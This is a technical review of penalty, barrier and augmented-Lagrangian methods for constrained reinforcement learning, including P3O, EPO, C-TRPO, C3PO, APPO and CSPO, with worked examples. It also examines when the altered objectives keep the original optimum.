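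The AntCircle result fits the theory well. PPO-Lagrangian uses little more than half of its allowance and FOCOPS about 70 per cent, while P3O uses over 90 per cent and earns more reward. An exact penalty gives a policy that meets the limit no reason to go further below it, and here using more of the allowance appears to have increased reward. But P3O's lead over FOCOPS is uncertain, because their confidence intervals for reward overlap.

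PointGather gives stronger evidence of an advantage in reward, since P3O and FOCOPS have the same average cost and P3O's reward is almost 50% higher. But that cost is 0.51, slightly above the limit, so Zhang and colleagues' description of P3O as satisfying the hard constraint is too strong for this task. The interval is ±0.10, which is consistent with an average cost on either side of the limit. We should expect a method that aims at the limit itself to make small errors in either direction, some of which will be violations.

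Zhang and colleagues also varied the cost limit on AntCircle. P3O's cost converged close to the limit each time, so the result does not depend on one threshold. Learning also remained stable over a wide range of κ values, which agrees with the theory that any sufficiently large κ has the same solution. This stability is a practical advantage over PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which they found sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate.

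The test with two limits used a navigation task in which an agent must reach a target. Running into hazards and hitting pillars were separate costs, with limits of 25 and 20. When P3O's objective included only one of the limits, it satisfied that limit but violated the other. With both included, it satisfied both but earned less reward than the other versions.

That run also shows P3O recovering from an infeasible start. The untrained agent violated the hazard limit because many hazards lay near its starting point, but it rarely hit pillars because random movement seldom took it that far. As it learned to move faster, the pillar limit became harder to meet, so the penalty had to control a new violation as well as correct the original one. The test compared P3O only with unconstrained PPO, so it does not show that P3O handles several limits better than other constrained methods.

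Zhang and colleagues extended the method to three agents that had to reach three destinations, with a shared limit of 0.5 collisions. The agents improved their reward while meeting the limit. They did better on both measures when a central value network could see all their observations during training, though each agent still acted on its own.

### A charge for each state

Two later algorithms share the abbreviation EPO. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the first, state-wise Exact Penalty Optimization, in *SafeRL-Kit*, as part of a toolkit for autonomous driving. The team, which included four of the P3O researchers, argues that a limit on average cost suits driving badly because it allows some unsafe runs if others are safe enough to compensate.

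The state-wise method learns Q(s,a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and Q_C(s,a), the same quantity for cost. It then trains a policy that picks one action π(s) in each state to maximise

average of [Q(s,π(s)) − κ × max(0, Q_C(s,π(s)) − d)]

The average is over states stored earlier in training. Reusing old data makes the method off-policy, and it needs far fewer new interactions than P3O, which discards each batch after an update.

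The two penalties differ mainly in when they average. P3O averages the cost first and then applies the max, whereas the state-wise method applies the max in each state and then averages. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the policy visits two states equally often, with predicted costs of 0 and 0.2. The average cost is 0.1, so P3O's penalty is zero. The state-wise penalty is κ times the average of 0 and 0.1, which is 0.25 at κ = 5. Because a safe state cannot offset a dangerous one, the state-wise problem is stricter than the usual CMDP. The state-wise method can therefore be exact for its own problem and still give up reward that a limit on average cost would allow.

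The closest alternative, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), trains a second network to output a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. State-wise Exact Penalty Optimization replaces that network with a single κ, set to 5. The researchers compared both methods with a conventional Lagrangian, using five seeds. In SpeedLimit, a race car earns reward for driving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 1.5 metres per second. In MetaDrive, a car must reach its destination through traffic at twice the benchmark's original density, and the cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

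| | Exact Penalty Optimization | FAC | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit reward | 684.86 ± 3.19 | 631.55 ± 34.92 | 565.50 ± 69.29 |
| SpeedLimit cost | 5.44 ± 0.53 | 7.83 ± 5.23 | 7.28 ± 3.11 |
| MetaDrive success rate | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| MetaDrive cost | 4.29 ± 0.71 | 3.29 ± 0.50 | 9.23 ± 4.88 |

The fixed penalty is best on SpeedLimit. On MetaDrive it is safer than the Lagrangian at about the same success rate, but FAC has a lower cost and a slightly lower success rate. The fixed penalty's narrower intervals on SpeedLimit support the researchers' view that removing the learned multipliers stabilises training. They also found that costs could fail to settle if κ was too small, while the learning curves were almost identical once κ was large enough. This matches the threshold in the theory, although such an experiment cannot show whether κ exceeds the multiplier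 of every state.

### A charge that grows with the violation

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) present the other algorithm called EPO in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*. They object that P3O's penalty has the same slope for large and small violations, so a badly infeasible policy returns to the feasible set too slowly. They also argue that the kink in the penalty gives inaccurate gradients near the limit. Raising κ would address the first objection, but it would also make the penalty steeper near the limit, where they want it to remain moderate.

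Their charge mixes a linear and a squared term. With x for the violation after rescaling, it is

κ × [αx + (1 − α)x²]

(The paper writes κ as 1/μ.) The weight α is 1 when x is at most 0.5, 0.5 when x is between 0.5 and 1, and 0 when x is above 1. Leaving out κ, the slope of the penalty is then 1 for small violations, between 1 and 1.5 for medium ones, and 2x for large ones. At x = 3, the push towards lower cost is six times as strong as near the limit.

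The Penalty Metric Network computes the terms of this formula with two value networks, one trained on the cost above the limit and the other on its square. A filter sets negative values to zero, so feasible policies receive no penalty, and a weighting layer combines the two outputs using α. The networks learn to estimate the violation, while the researchers' three-part rule sets the weights that determine the penalty's shape.

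Gao and colleagues prove that when α = 1, the problem with this penalty has the same solution as the original problem at a finite κ. For other weights, their convergence theorem lets κ grow without bound. Han and Mangasarian's condition is less strict because it depends only on the penalty's slope at zero violation. With α = 0.5 that slope is 0.5, so the penalty can still be exact if κ is twice as large. Only α = 0, the purely squared penalty, loses exactness, and the algorithm uses that weight only far from the limit. The formula as written can therefore keep the exact solution while penalizing large violations more heavily.

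The version used in training removes the kink by replacing max(0, u) with log(1 + eᵘ), where u is the rescaled cost minus the limit. This function is 0.69 at the limit and still 0.31 at u = −1, so it penalizes feasible policies too. The algorithm also multiplies κ by eᵘ, which it treats as a constant when computing gradients. With α = 1, the implied multiplier at the limit is κ/2, so training can settle exactly at the limit only if κ = 2λ*. A larger κ leaves the policy below the limit, and a smaller one leaves it above.

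In the one-state example without rescaling, κ = 2 gives p = 0.2, but κ = 10 gives p = 0. The smooth version therefore loses the main benefit of an exact penalty, that overestimating κ doesn't harm the solution. The algorithm also raises κ after each batch, which favours safety over reward. Gao and colleagues claim that this version converges to the feasible set, which is a weaker result than converging to the best feasible policy.

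Smoothing may still be worthwhile if it makes training more reliable. On the navigation task PointGoal1, a smooth penalty trained more stably than one with a kink, and a mixture of linear and squared terms did better than either alone. These tests cover one task, and the paper's main comparisons use only three seeds, so they are modest evidence that the added complexity is needed.

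## The case for combining the two or replacing both

A log barrier is undefined once a policy exceeds the safety limit, and an exact penalty has no effect until then, so a single formula can use a barrier on the safe side and a penalty on the other. Some researchers instead leave the reward objective unchanged and build the barrier into the rule that limits the size of each policy update. Others combine a penalty with a learned Lagrange multiplier, so the penalty can be mild.

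### Barriers that continue past the limit

The log-barrier extension follows the logarithm until the curve reaches a chosen slope, then continues as a straight line. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the extension from a 2022 paper by Kervadec and colleagues on constrained deep networks and uses it in an algorithm called Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization.

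The extension caps the log barrier's implied multiplier, 1/(t × margin), at t. The logarithm reaches this slope when

1/(t × margin) = t, which gives margin = 1/t²

At this junction the barrier's charge, −(1/t) × log(margin), is (2/t) × log t. The straight line starts from that value and rises by t for every further unit of cost:

charge = (2/t) × log t + t × (1/t² − margin) = t × (C(π) − d) + (1/t) + (2/t) × log t

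The last two terms are constants, so the line rises at a fixed rate of t per unit of cost, the same slope as an exact penalty with κ = t. But the line begins slightly inside the limit, and it has no kink because it meets the logarithm at the same height and slope.

In the one-state example, t = 20 puts the junction at a margin of 0.0025, or p = 0.1975. At p = 0.5, IPO's objective is undefined, but the extended barrier has a multiplier of 20 and moves the policy back towards the limit. The best policy is still p = 0.15, as with the plain barrier, because the multiplier there is 1, below the cap of 20.

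The cap matters if t is below λ*. If the risky action's reward were 30 instead of 1, λ* would be 30. With t = 20, the gain from taking the risky action more often would then exceed the added penalty at every p, and the best policy would be p = 1. A plain barrier would have kept the policy feasible at any t. The extension gives up this protection in return for an objective that is defined everywhere. It also makes t control both how close to the limit the policy settles and how strongly the objective corrects a violation.

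Yang and colleagues add an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the algorithm generates itself. The bonus is largest for actions whose cost advantage is large relative to the current margin, and a gate switches it off when the policy is far inside the limit. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, it treats very costly and very cautious actions alike. The 2025 version therefore gives the bonus only when the update reduces cost. Its gate stays open when the policy is over the limit, whereas the gate in the conference version (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closes as the policy moves away from the limit in either direction.

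The bonus adds a term to their bound on the gap between the altered objective and the best feasible reward. With m constraints, the bound is m/t plus the largest possible bonus for each constraint. They scale the bonus so that its maximum is about ω times the largest value of the objective, where ω is a weight the user sets. Raising t shrinks only the m/t term, so the bound goes to zero only if ω does too.

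Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, begin with a penalty and let some of it through to the safe side. They illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent can reach a diamond by five paths, with costs from 0 to 4, and the limit is 2. An ordinary penalty charges only for the paths that cost 3 and 4. Their permeable barrier also charges a little for the path that costs 2 and almost nothing for the two cheaper ones. If x is the predicted cost minus the limit, the permeable barrier replaces max(0, x) with the softplus function

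(1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

This is the function Gao and colleagues used to smooth their penalty, with an adjustable β. Its slope rises from nearly 0 well inside the limit to 1/2 at the limit and nearly 1 far beyond it. A larger β makes this change more sudden and reduces the penalty inside the limit. Dey and colleagues use binary search to find a suitable β, much as Liu and colleagues do for t.

The method also multiplies the penalty by a parameter χ, which rises after a violation and falls when the policy is under the limit. The implied multiplier is therefore χ times the softplus slope. Dey and colleagues leave χ out of the objective they analyse, but the softplus slope is always below 1, so without χ the method could not enforce any limit with λ* ≥ 1. In the example, β = 20 and a fixed χ of 5 give p = 0.13, well under the limit of 0.2. When χ is allowed to adjust, it keeps falling while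 p is below the limit and settles only when p = 0.2 and χ = 2.

So χ behaves like the multiplier in a primal-dual method, and learning it removes the margin that the smooth curve would otherwise leave. The curve damps the oscillation because the implied multiplier changes as soon as the policy moves. However, χ needs an initial value and a learning rate, the same two settings that Dey and colleagues criticise Lagrangian methods for depending on.

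### Barriers in the distance between policies

The extension and the permeable barrier both change the objective. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) instead changes how the distance between policies is measured. It builds on TRPO, which maximises the surrogate reward over a trust region, the set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the current one. Achiam and colleagues' CPO cuts off the part of the trust region that exceeds the safety limit. The paper's method, constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), redefines the distance so that the trust region contains only safe policies.

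It does this by adding a term that depends on how much of the margin an update would use up. Let r be the new policy's predicted margin divided by the current margin. With a logarithmic barrier, the added distance is

β × (r − 1 − log r)

where β is a safety parameter, unrelated to Dey and colleagues' β. The expression comes from taking the barrier −log(margin) and subtracting its tangent line at the current policy, a construction known as a Bregman divergence. With β = 1, the added distance is 0 if the margin does not change, 0.19 if the update uses half of it, 1.40 if it uses nine tenths and 3.62 if it uses 99 per cent. It goes to infinity as the predicted margin goes to zero, so a trust region of any finite size excludes policies that would reach the limit.

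Subtracting the tangent keeps the optimum in place. The added distance and its slope are both zero at the current policy, so the barrier does not push a policy that stays where it is and only penalizes large moves towards the limit. If the trust region lets each update use half of the remaining margin, a policy that starts at p = 0 moves to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, and approaches the limit of 0.2 without crossing it. IPO with t = 20, by contrast, stops at 0.15.

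The four values are also the best policies under an ordinary log barrier with t = 10, 20, 40 and 80. In this example, C-TRPO therefore follows the central path as if t doubled after each update, but no one has to choose a schedule for t.

Near the current policy, the barrier's curvature is β/margin² in the direction in parameter space that changes the cost, and zero in directions that don't. As the margin shrinks, updates take smaller steps towards the limit but can still improve the reward by moving alongside it. As β approaches zero, the method becomes CPO. A very large β prevents almost any increase in cost.

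Milosevic and colleagues prove that, given exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, a policy that starts safe stays safe and converges to the best feasible one. The proof assumes a parametrisation that can represent every policy, as a table of action probabilities can. If several feasible policies are equally good, the method converges to the one nearest the starting policy under the new distance, and that policy reaches a limit only when the best feasible return requires it. On tasks where incurring more cost doesn't increase reward, the method would therefore leave part of the allowance unused, as IPO did when Liu and colleagues loosened the Point-Gather limit.

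The practical algorithm is less secure because it predicts the new policy's cost with the surrogate, and errors in that prediction can take the policy over the limit. Milosevic and colleagues did not analyse how it behaves with a finite number of samples. In their experiments they also replaced −log x with x log x, which performed better. With this change, the added distance rises only to β times the current margin as the predicted margin goes to zero, instead of going to infinity. C-TRPO still rejects any policy with a predicted cost over the limit, but if the current margin is small enough, one update can use up all of it.

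When the current policy is unsafe, its margin is negative and the added distance is undefined. C-TRPO then ignores the reward and takes ordinary TRPO steps to reduce the cost. If it returned to maximising reward as soon as the policy was feasible, it could get stuck at the limit, where the tiny margin leaves almost no room for an update. It therefore keeps taking these steps until the cost falls below a fraction of the limit, which Milosevic and colleagues set at 0.8. In the example, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 would reduce p to 0.16 before maximising reward again. The full limit of 0.2 then applies.

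C-TRPO thus keeps the original objective at the price of a separate recovery phase and TRPO's more expensive updates.

### A penalty that moves with the policy

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, set out to remove both of these costs by returning to an exact penalty. Their algorithm, C3PO, adds one term to PPO. If b is the current margin, each update maximises

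predicted gain in reward − κ × max(0, predicted rise in cost − min(b, w × b))

with w between 0 and 1. For a feasible policy, min(b, w × b) is w × b, so the penalty begins when an update would use more than a fraction w of the margin. Setting w = 1 gives P3O's objective exactly.

With w = 0.5 and κ = 2, the one-state policy again moves from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. The threshold moves closer to the limit after every update, so the policy can get as close to p = 0.2 as needed. But a softplus penalty with a fixed χ generally leaves the best policy away from the limit, no matter how long training continues.

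For a policy over the limit, b is negative and min(b, w × b) is b, so the penalty is again the same as P3O's. At p = 0.5, where b = −0.3, the penalty stays active until the predicted cost has fallen by 0.3. No recovery phase is needed, and reward still has some influence while the policy returns to the limit.

Approaching the safety limit slowly may help when the policy is a neural network. The limit is then a curved, non-convex surface, and Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches it too early can settle in a local optimum that is feasible but has a poor reward. A policy that stays away from the limit while it is still improving quickly has a better chance of meeting it at a good point. In a small problem that linear programming can solve, the route to the limit makes little difference. The argument is heuristic, but if it is correct, caution during training can raise the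 final reward, contrary to the usual assumption that safety during training reduces reward.

Milosevic and colleagues also prove that the penalised update has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the constrained update's multiplier. That multiplier is unknown, so they have to choose κ, and they raise it on a linear schedule. While κ is too small, the policy can exceed both the moving threshold and the limit. They intend C3PO for training in which only the final policy must be feasible, so they drop C-TRPO's aim of a trust region that contains only safe policies.

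### Penalties joined to a learned multiplier

A squared penalty alone leaves the policy over the limit, and a learned multiplier alone tends to oscillate around it. The augmented Lagrangian uses both. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to PPO under the name APPO. For one constraint, each policy update maximises

J(π) − (σ/2) × [max(0, λ/σ + C(π) − d)² − (λ/σ)²]

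where σ is a penalty factor, λ is the current multiplier, and clipped surrogates stand in for J and C. The implied multiplier is

max(0, λ + σ × (C(π) − d))

The update sets λ to this value. The second term in the implied multiplier comes from the squared penalty and responds to the violation immediately. Stooke and colleagues achieved a similar effect by adding a term for the size of the violation directly to the multiplier.

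With σ = 10 and λ = 0 in the example, the best policy is p = 0.3, which is 0.1 over the limit. The multiplier then rises by 10 × 0.1 to 1, and the next policy is exactly p = 0.2. Two updates are enough because the example is linear and each update finds the exact maximum. Dai and colleagues show that near the optimum the violation is roughly (λ* − λ)/σ, so a finite σ is enough once λ has been learned.

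At λ = 1, where the plain Lagrangian is flat, the augmented Lagrangian has a single peak at p = 0.2 for any positive σ. Dai and colleagues prove more generally that, above some finite σ, the augmented problem and the constrained update have the same feasible optimal solutions. They contrast this with the difficulty of choosing κ in P3O.

The correction also starts before the policy reaches the limit, at a margin of λ/σ, which is 0.1 when λ = 1 and σ = 10. This early correction resembles a barrier's, but it disappears when λ is zero, so a new training run that starts with λ = 0 gets no correction until its first violation.

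Dai and colleagues also raise σ during training. They measure how far the policy is from satisfying the constraint, or from using all of its allowance when λ is positive, and multiply σ by a constant whenever that distance exceeds 1/σ. This rule avoids guessing σ in advance, but it never lowers σ. A larger σ magnifies the effect of errors in the estimated cost. An error of 0.05 shifts the implied multiplier by 0.5 at σ = 10 and by 5 at σ = 100.

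More recent algorithms also use an augmented Lagrangian. *PPO-EAL* (2026) combines one with PPO's clipped surrogates for robot control, and sets the multiplier's learning rate separately from the penalty coefficient, whereas APPO uses σ for both. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to limits that must hold in every state, which requires a network to learn the multiplier as a function of the state. Such networks are prone to instability. The squared term compensates for their slow response and makes the problem locally convex around the optimum.

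### CSPO's scaled correction

APPO uses the same σ wherever the policy is. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon object that the right strength of correction depends on how quickly the cost changes with the network's parameters. Suppose the policy is over the limit by v and the gradient of its cost has length G. If the cost were linear, the smallest parameter change that removed the violation would have length v/G. For v = 0.1, that is 0.05 where the cost is steep (G = 2) and 0.2 where it is flat (G = 0.5). The gradient of an ordinary squared penalty is proportional to v × G, so it is four times larger at the steep point, where the smaller change is needed.

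Their algorithm, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), divides the squared penalty by G² to correct this. It maximises

J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d) − (α/2) × w × max(0, C(π) − d)²

where w = 1/(G² + ε) and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. (This w is unrelated to C3PO's.) At the start of an update, the gradient of the last term is the shortest correction multiplied by α, so α is roughly the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. CSPO computes w once per update, which takes one extra gradient calculation, and then holds it fixed. The multiplier follows the usual primal-dual rule.

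The scaling affects recovery as intended. On a simulated humanoid task, the policy took an average of 2.3 training epochs to become feasible again where the cost gradient was small and 6.2 where it was large.

Belouadah and colleagues prove that CSPO preserves the stationary solutions of the original problem. These policies satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, meaning that they are feasible, the reward gradient equals λ times the cost gradient for some λ ≥ 0, and complementary slackness holds. The proof relies on the squared term and its slope both being zero for any feasible policy, so adding the term while keeping the constraint changes none of the conditions, whatever the values of α and w.

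This result does not guarantee that training will produce the same best policy, because a KKT solution to a non-convex problem may be only a local optimum. The result also concerns the surrogate problem that each update solves, so it does not remove the surrogate's errors.

CSPO's effective multiplier is λ plus α × w × v. If p itself is the parameter in the one-state example, then G = 1 and w is about 1. At p = 0.5 with λ = 0 and α = 0.85, the effective multiplier is only 0.26, so p keeps rising until λ has grown. P3O with κ = 2 would start lowering p immediately. CSPO's behavior here is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee that the correction reduces a violation holds only above a threshold proportional to 1/α.

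The correction also acts only when p is above 0.2. When p has fallen below 0.2 but λ is still above 1, the squared term is zero, and p keeps falling as it would in a plain primal-dual method. APPO damps the swing in both directions because its implied multiplier drops as soon as the policy is under the limit. Belouadah and colleagues describe CSPO with w = 1 as similar in style to APPO, but the two differ in this respect.

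The choice of α depends on the task. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for locomotion, where violations tend to be sudden and large, and 0.3 for navigation. They also propose setting α to the current violation divided by the limit, capped at 1, so that a cost of 30 against a limit of 25 gives α = 0.2. The weight w is harder to control because it depends on an estimated gradient. If the estimated gradient is half as long as the true one, w is about four times too large. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly, and they clip and smooth w to reduce the effect.

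## Whether the altered objective has the original solution

Training on an altered objective solves the constrained problem only if the best policy under the new objective is also the best feasible policy. In the one-state example, reward and cost both equal p, the limit is 0.2, and the best feasible policy is p = 0.2. The altered objectives have these solutions:

| Objective | Best policy | Examples |
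|---|---|---|
| Log barrier: p + (1/t) × log(0.2 − p) | p = 0.2 − 1/t | 0.15 at t = 20, 0.18 at t = 50 |
| Squared penalty: p − (σ/2) × max(0, p − 0.2)² | p = 0.2 + 1/σ | 0.25 at σ = 20, 0.22 at σ = 50 |
| Exact penalty with κ above 1: p − κ × max(0, p − 0.2) | p = 0.2 | 0.2 at κ = 2 and at κ = 20 |
| Exact penalty with κ below 1 | p = 1 | 1 at κ = 0.9 |

The errors of the barrier and the squared penalty shrink gradually as t and σ grow, respectively, but the exact penalty's error is zero once κ exceeds λ* = 1.

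IPO and P3O each have a theorem that extends this pattern to other problems. Both proofs use a step that is valid for convex problems but not, in general, for neural networks.

### The barrier's m/t bound

Liu and colleagues state that with m constraints, IPO's solution is within m/t of the constrained optimum. Let πₜ be the best policy under the barrier objective and bᵢ its margin on constraint i. The gradient of the barrier objective is zero at πₜ, so

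∇J(πₜ) = λ₁∇C₁(πₜ) + … + λₘ∇Cₘ(πₜ), where λᵢ = 1/(t × bᵢ)

The Lagrangian with these multipliers therefore also has zero gradient at πₜ. If πₜ maximises that Lagrangian, the maximum is

J(πₜ) + λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ = J(πₜ) + m/t

because each product λᵢbᵢ equals 1/t. The maximum of the Lagrangian is never below the best feasible reward, which gives

J(π*) − J(πₜ) ≤ m/t

In the one-state example at t = 20, the loss is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, which is exactly 1/t, so no smaller bound could hold for every problem.

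The theorem's wording is slightly wrong because it compares the constrained optimum with the value of IPO's objective, which includes the logarithm. At t = 20 the highest value of that objective is about 0.0002, so the gap is almost 0.2, four times the bound. The proof supports the inequality above, which compares only rewards.

How much m/t matters depends on the scale of the rewards. If the risky action earned 30 instead of 1, the best feasible reward would be 6, and the barrier at t = 20 would still lose 0.05. IPO's version of the bound also applies to PPO's clipped surrogate, which measures an average advantage per step. A gain of 1 in total discounted reward raises that average by about 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 a surrogate loss of 1/t can correspond to a loss of about 100/t in total discounted reward.

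The actual loss can also be smaller than m/t. If the limit is 1.5, no policy in the example can reach it, and the barrier's best policy is p = 1 for any t above 2, as in the original problem.

### The step that needs convexity

The derivation assumed that πₜ maximises the Lagrangian. Liu and colleagues infer this from the zero gradient, but the gradient is also zero at a minimum, a saddle point or a local maximum that isn't global. The inference is valid if the reward is concave in the variables being trained and every cost is convex in them. For a neural network, the reward is generally not concave in the weights, and the costs are generally not convex.

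A small task shows what can go wrong. An agent makes up to two choices, each between a cautious and a bold action. Acting cautiously at the first choice ends the run with no reward. Acting boldly incurs a cost of 5 and leads to the second choice, where acting boldly again earns a reward of 25. The limit on expected cost is 1, and there is no discounting. If p and q are the probabilities of acting boldly at the first and second choice, the expected reward is 25pq and the expected cost is 5p. The best feasible policy has p = 0.2 and q = 1, which gives an expected reward of 5.

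Now suppose that the network cannot tell the two situations apart, so p and q are always equal. Writing x for 5p, the reward is x² and the cost is x. The problem becomes

maximise x² for x between 0 and 5, subject to x ≤ 1

The network's best feasible policy is x = 1, with a reward of 1.

At t = 20, the barrier objective x² + (1/20) × log(1 − x) is highest at x = 0.974. The reward there is 0.9493, so the loss is 0.0507, slightly more than the bound of 0.05. The implied multiplier is 1.95, and the Lagrangian x² + 1.95(1 − x) has zero slope at x = 0.974, but that point is its minimum. Its maximum is about 17, at x = 5.

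The bound fails by very little here, and only because the reward is curved. Local optima can cause much larger failures. If gradient steps lead a network to a local optimum with a reward of 0.3 when another feasible policy would earn 0.9, raising t does not reduce the gap of 0.6. So m/t does not bound how much reward a trained network loses. An exact penalty would leave the network at the same optimum, so this is not a reason to prefer one objective over the other.

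### Occupancy measures

For the full class of policies, a change of variables makes the problem convex. The occupancy measure ν(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

The expected reward is the sum of ν(s,a)r(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in ν. A table of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy measure if it satisfies one equation for each state s:

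total of ν(s,a) over actions = (1 − γ) × P(s₀ = s) + γ × flow into s

The flow into s is the sum, over all s′ and a′, of ν(s′,a′) times the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. These equations are linear too, so the CMDP becomes a linear programme, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Dividing ν(s,a) in a solution by the sum of ν over all actions in s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in s.

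In the two-choice task, the reward 25pq is not concave in the probabilities p and q. Averaging the policies (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a reward of 6.25, although the average of the two policies' rewards is 12.5. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a reward of 12.5, because the reward is linear in the occupancy measure. The averaged measure describes an agent that makes the bold choice both times in half of its runs. Its policy is p = 0.5 and q = 1, because the agent reaches the second choice only after a bold first choice. The network with p = q cannot represent this policy.

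The margin is also linear in ν, and the logarithm of a linear function is concave, so the barrier objective is concave in ν and any point with zero gradient is a global maximum. Liu and colleagues' argument is therefore valid when J is the true reward. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, restate a result that extends this to policies. If every policy that gives each action a positive probability visits every state, then small changes in the policy correspond to small changes in ν, and vice versa. A local maximum among policies is then a local maximum in ν, and therefore a global one.

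*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses the same structure, under the name hidden convexity, to study penalised policy gradients. Its main method uses a squared penalty, but according to the paper, an exact penalty is easier to analyse when the functions are not smooth.

The linear programme also gives evidence that the barrier's error is real rather than a product of a loose proof. Lee, Yang and Park (2026), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, apply a log barrier to a related linear programme whose unknowns are the action values Q(s,a). Each value must be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The barrier's slopes serve as approximate multipliers, as in IPO, and strict convexity guarantees that the point with zero gradient is the unique minimum. They prove upper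 and lower bounds on the error in Q, both proportional to 1/t. Their problem has no safety limit, so the result supports IPO's 1/t rate only by analogy, but the one-state example has exactly that rate.

### Policies that a network can represent

A neural network can represent only some policies, and the set of occupancy measures it can produce need not be convex. Paternain and colleagues bound the effect of this restriction on the Lagrangian. Suppose the network can approximate every policy so that, in any state, its action probabilities differ from the policy's by at most ε in total. (This ε is unrelated to PPO's clipping range.) The two occupancy measures then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, so the error stays bounded over a long run.

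Let D be the lowest Lagrangian bound when only the network's policies are available. It is at most the best feasible reward of any policy, and falls below it by no more than

(B₀ + B × Λ) × ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ is the largest reward per step, B is the largest cost per step, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers when every limit is tighter by Bε/(1 − γ). If B₀, B and Λ are all 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 2, on a scale where the largest possible total reward is 100. But if no policy can meet the tighter limits, Λ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

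A small shortfall in D does not show that the network has a good feasible policy. In the two-choice task with p = q, D is 5, the same as the best feasible reward of any policy. At λ = 5, the Lagrangian equals 5 at both x = 0 and x = 5. But the network's best feasible policy earns only 1, because earning 5 at a cost of 1 would require mixing those two extremes.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation. Most networks in this field output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy. For example, a single bell curve cannot represent an even choice between swerving left and right without also giving high probability to driving straight ahead.

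In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe bridge, which was on the shorter route, with 99 per cent probability. The researchers made the representation coarser by merging neighbouring grid squares, so that the policy had to treat them alike. This widened the duality gap (the difference between the lowest Lagrangian bound and the best feasible reward). With very coarse merging, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

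Their convergence theorem for primal-dual training also assumes that the learner can maximise the Lagrangian to within a fixed error for every multiplier. Liu and colleagues need a similar guarantee for their proof, but they try to derive it from the gradient being zero. Neither paper proves the assumption for neural networks, so the evidence for it has to come from experience with unconstrained reinforcement learning.

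### What Müller and Cayci prove about bias

Milosevic and colleagues cite Müller and Cayci for the claim that barrier methods introduce bias, meaning that the altered problem has different solutions from the original. The claim is true, as the one-state example shows, but the cited paper studies problems with no cost limit. Its main regulariser is a penalty of τ times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, which encourages exploration and does not keep the agent away from a safety limit.

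The paper first gives the standard bound that the loss of reward is at most τ times the distance from the reference policy to the nearest optimal policy. This holds because the regularised solution scores at least as well on the regularised objective as any optimal policy, whose score is its reward minus τ times its distance from the reference policy.

This argument fails for a log barrier when the limit binds. The optimal policy then has a margin of zero, so its barrier penalty and the bound are both infinite. The m/t bound avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the barrier's value at the optimal policy.

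Müller and Cayci's main result is that the entropy error falls exponentially as 1/τ grows, at a rate that depends on the problem, which puts it far below the standard bound. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. For example, if two actions have rewards that differ by 1 and the reference policy picks them equally often, the regularised policy at τ = 0.05 picks the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e²⁰), or about two in a billion. A cost barrier with the same weight, t = 20, loses 0.05 in the one-state example, so applying the paper's exponential rate to barrier bias would greatly underestimate it.

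The paper also covers other regularisers. The closest to IPO's barrier is a logarithm of the action probabilities, whose error has upper and lower bounds of order 1/t. But this regulariser keeps each action's probability away from zero, whereas IPO's barrier keeps the policy's cost away from a limit. The direct support for a 1/t bias in IPO therefore comes from the theory of the central path and from solved examples.

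### The threshold for an exact penalty

Zhang and colleagues claim that P3O's penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same set of solutions whenever κ is at least as large as the greatest multiplier. Their proof has two halves. For one constraint, with v(π) as the violation, the first half is the chain

J(π) − κv(π) ≤ J(π) − λ*v(π) ≤ J(π) + λ*(d − C(π)) ≤ J(π*)

The first inequality uses κ ≥ λ*. The second holds because the violation is at least C(π) − d. The third holds if π* maximises the Lagrangian, whose value at π* is J(π*) by complementary slackness. Since π* is feasible, its penalised score is also J(π*). No policy can score higher, so π* solves the penalised problem.

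The second half has to show that the penalised problem has no infeasible solutions. Zhang and colleagues suppose it has one and apply the same chain, which shows that π* scores at least as well. The two policies could be tied, so this is not the contradiction they claim.

In the one-state example with κ = 1, the penalised objective equals 0.2 for every p from 0.2 to 1, so p = 1 is a solution even though it exceeds the limit by 0.8. The theorem is therefore false when κ equals the largest multiplier.

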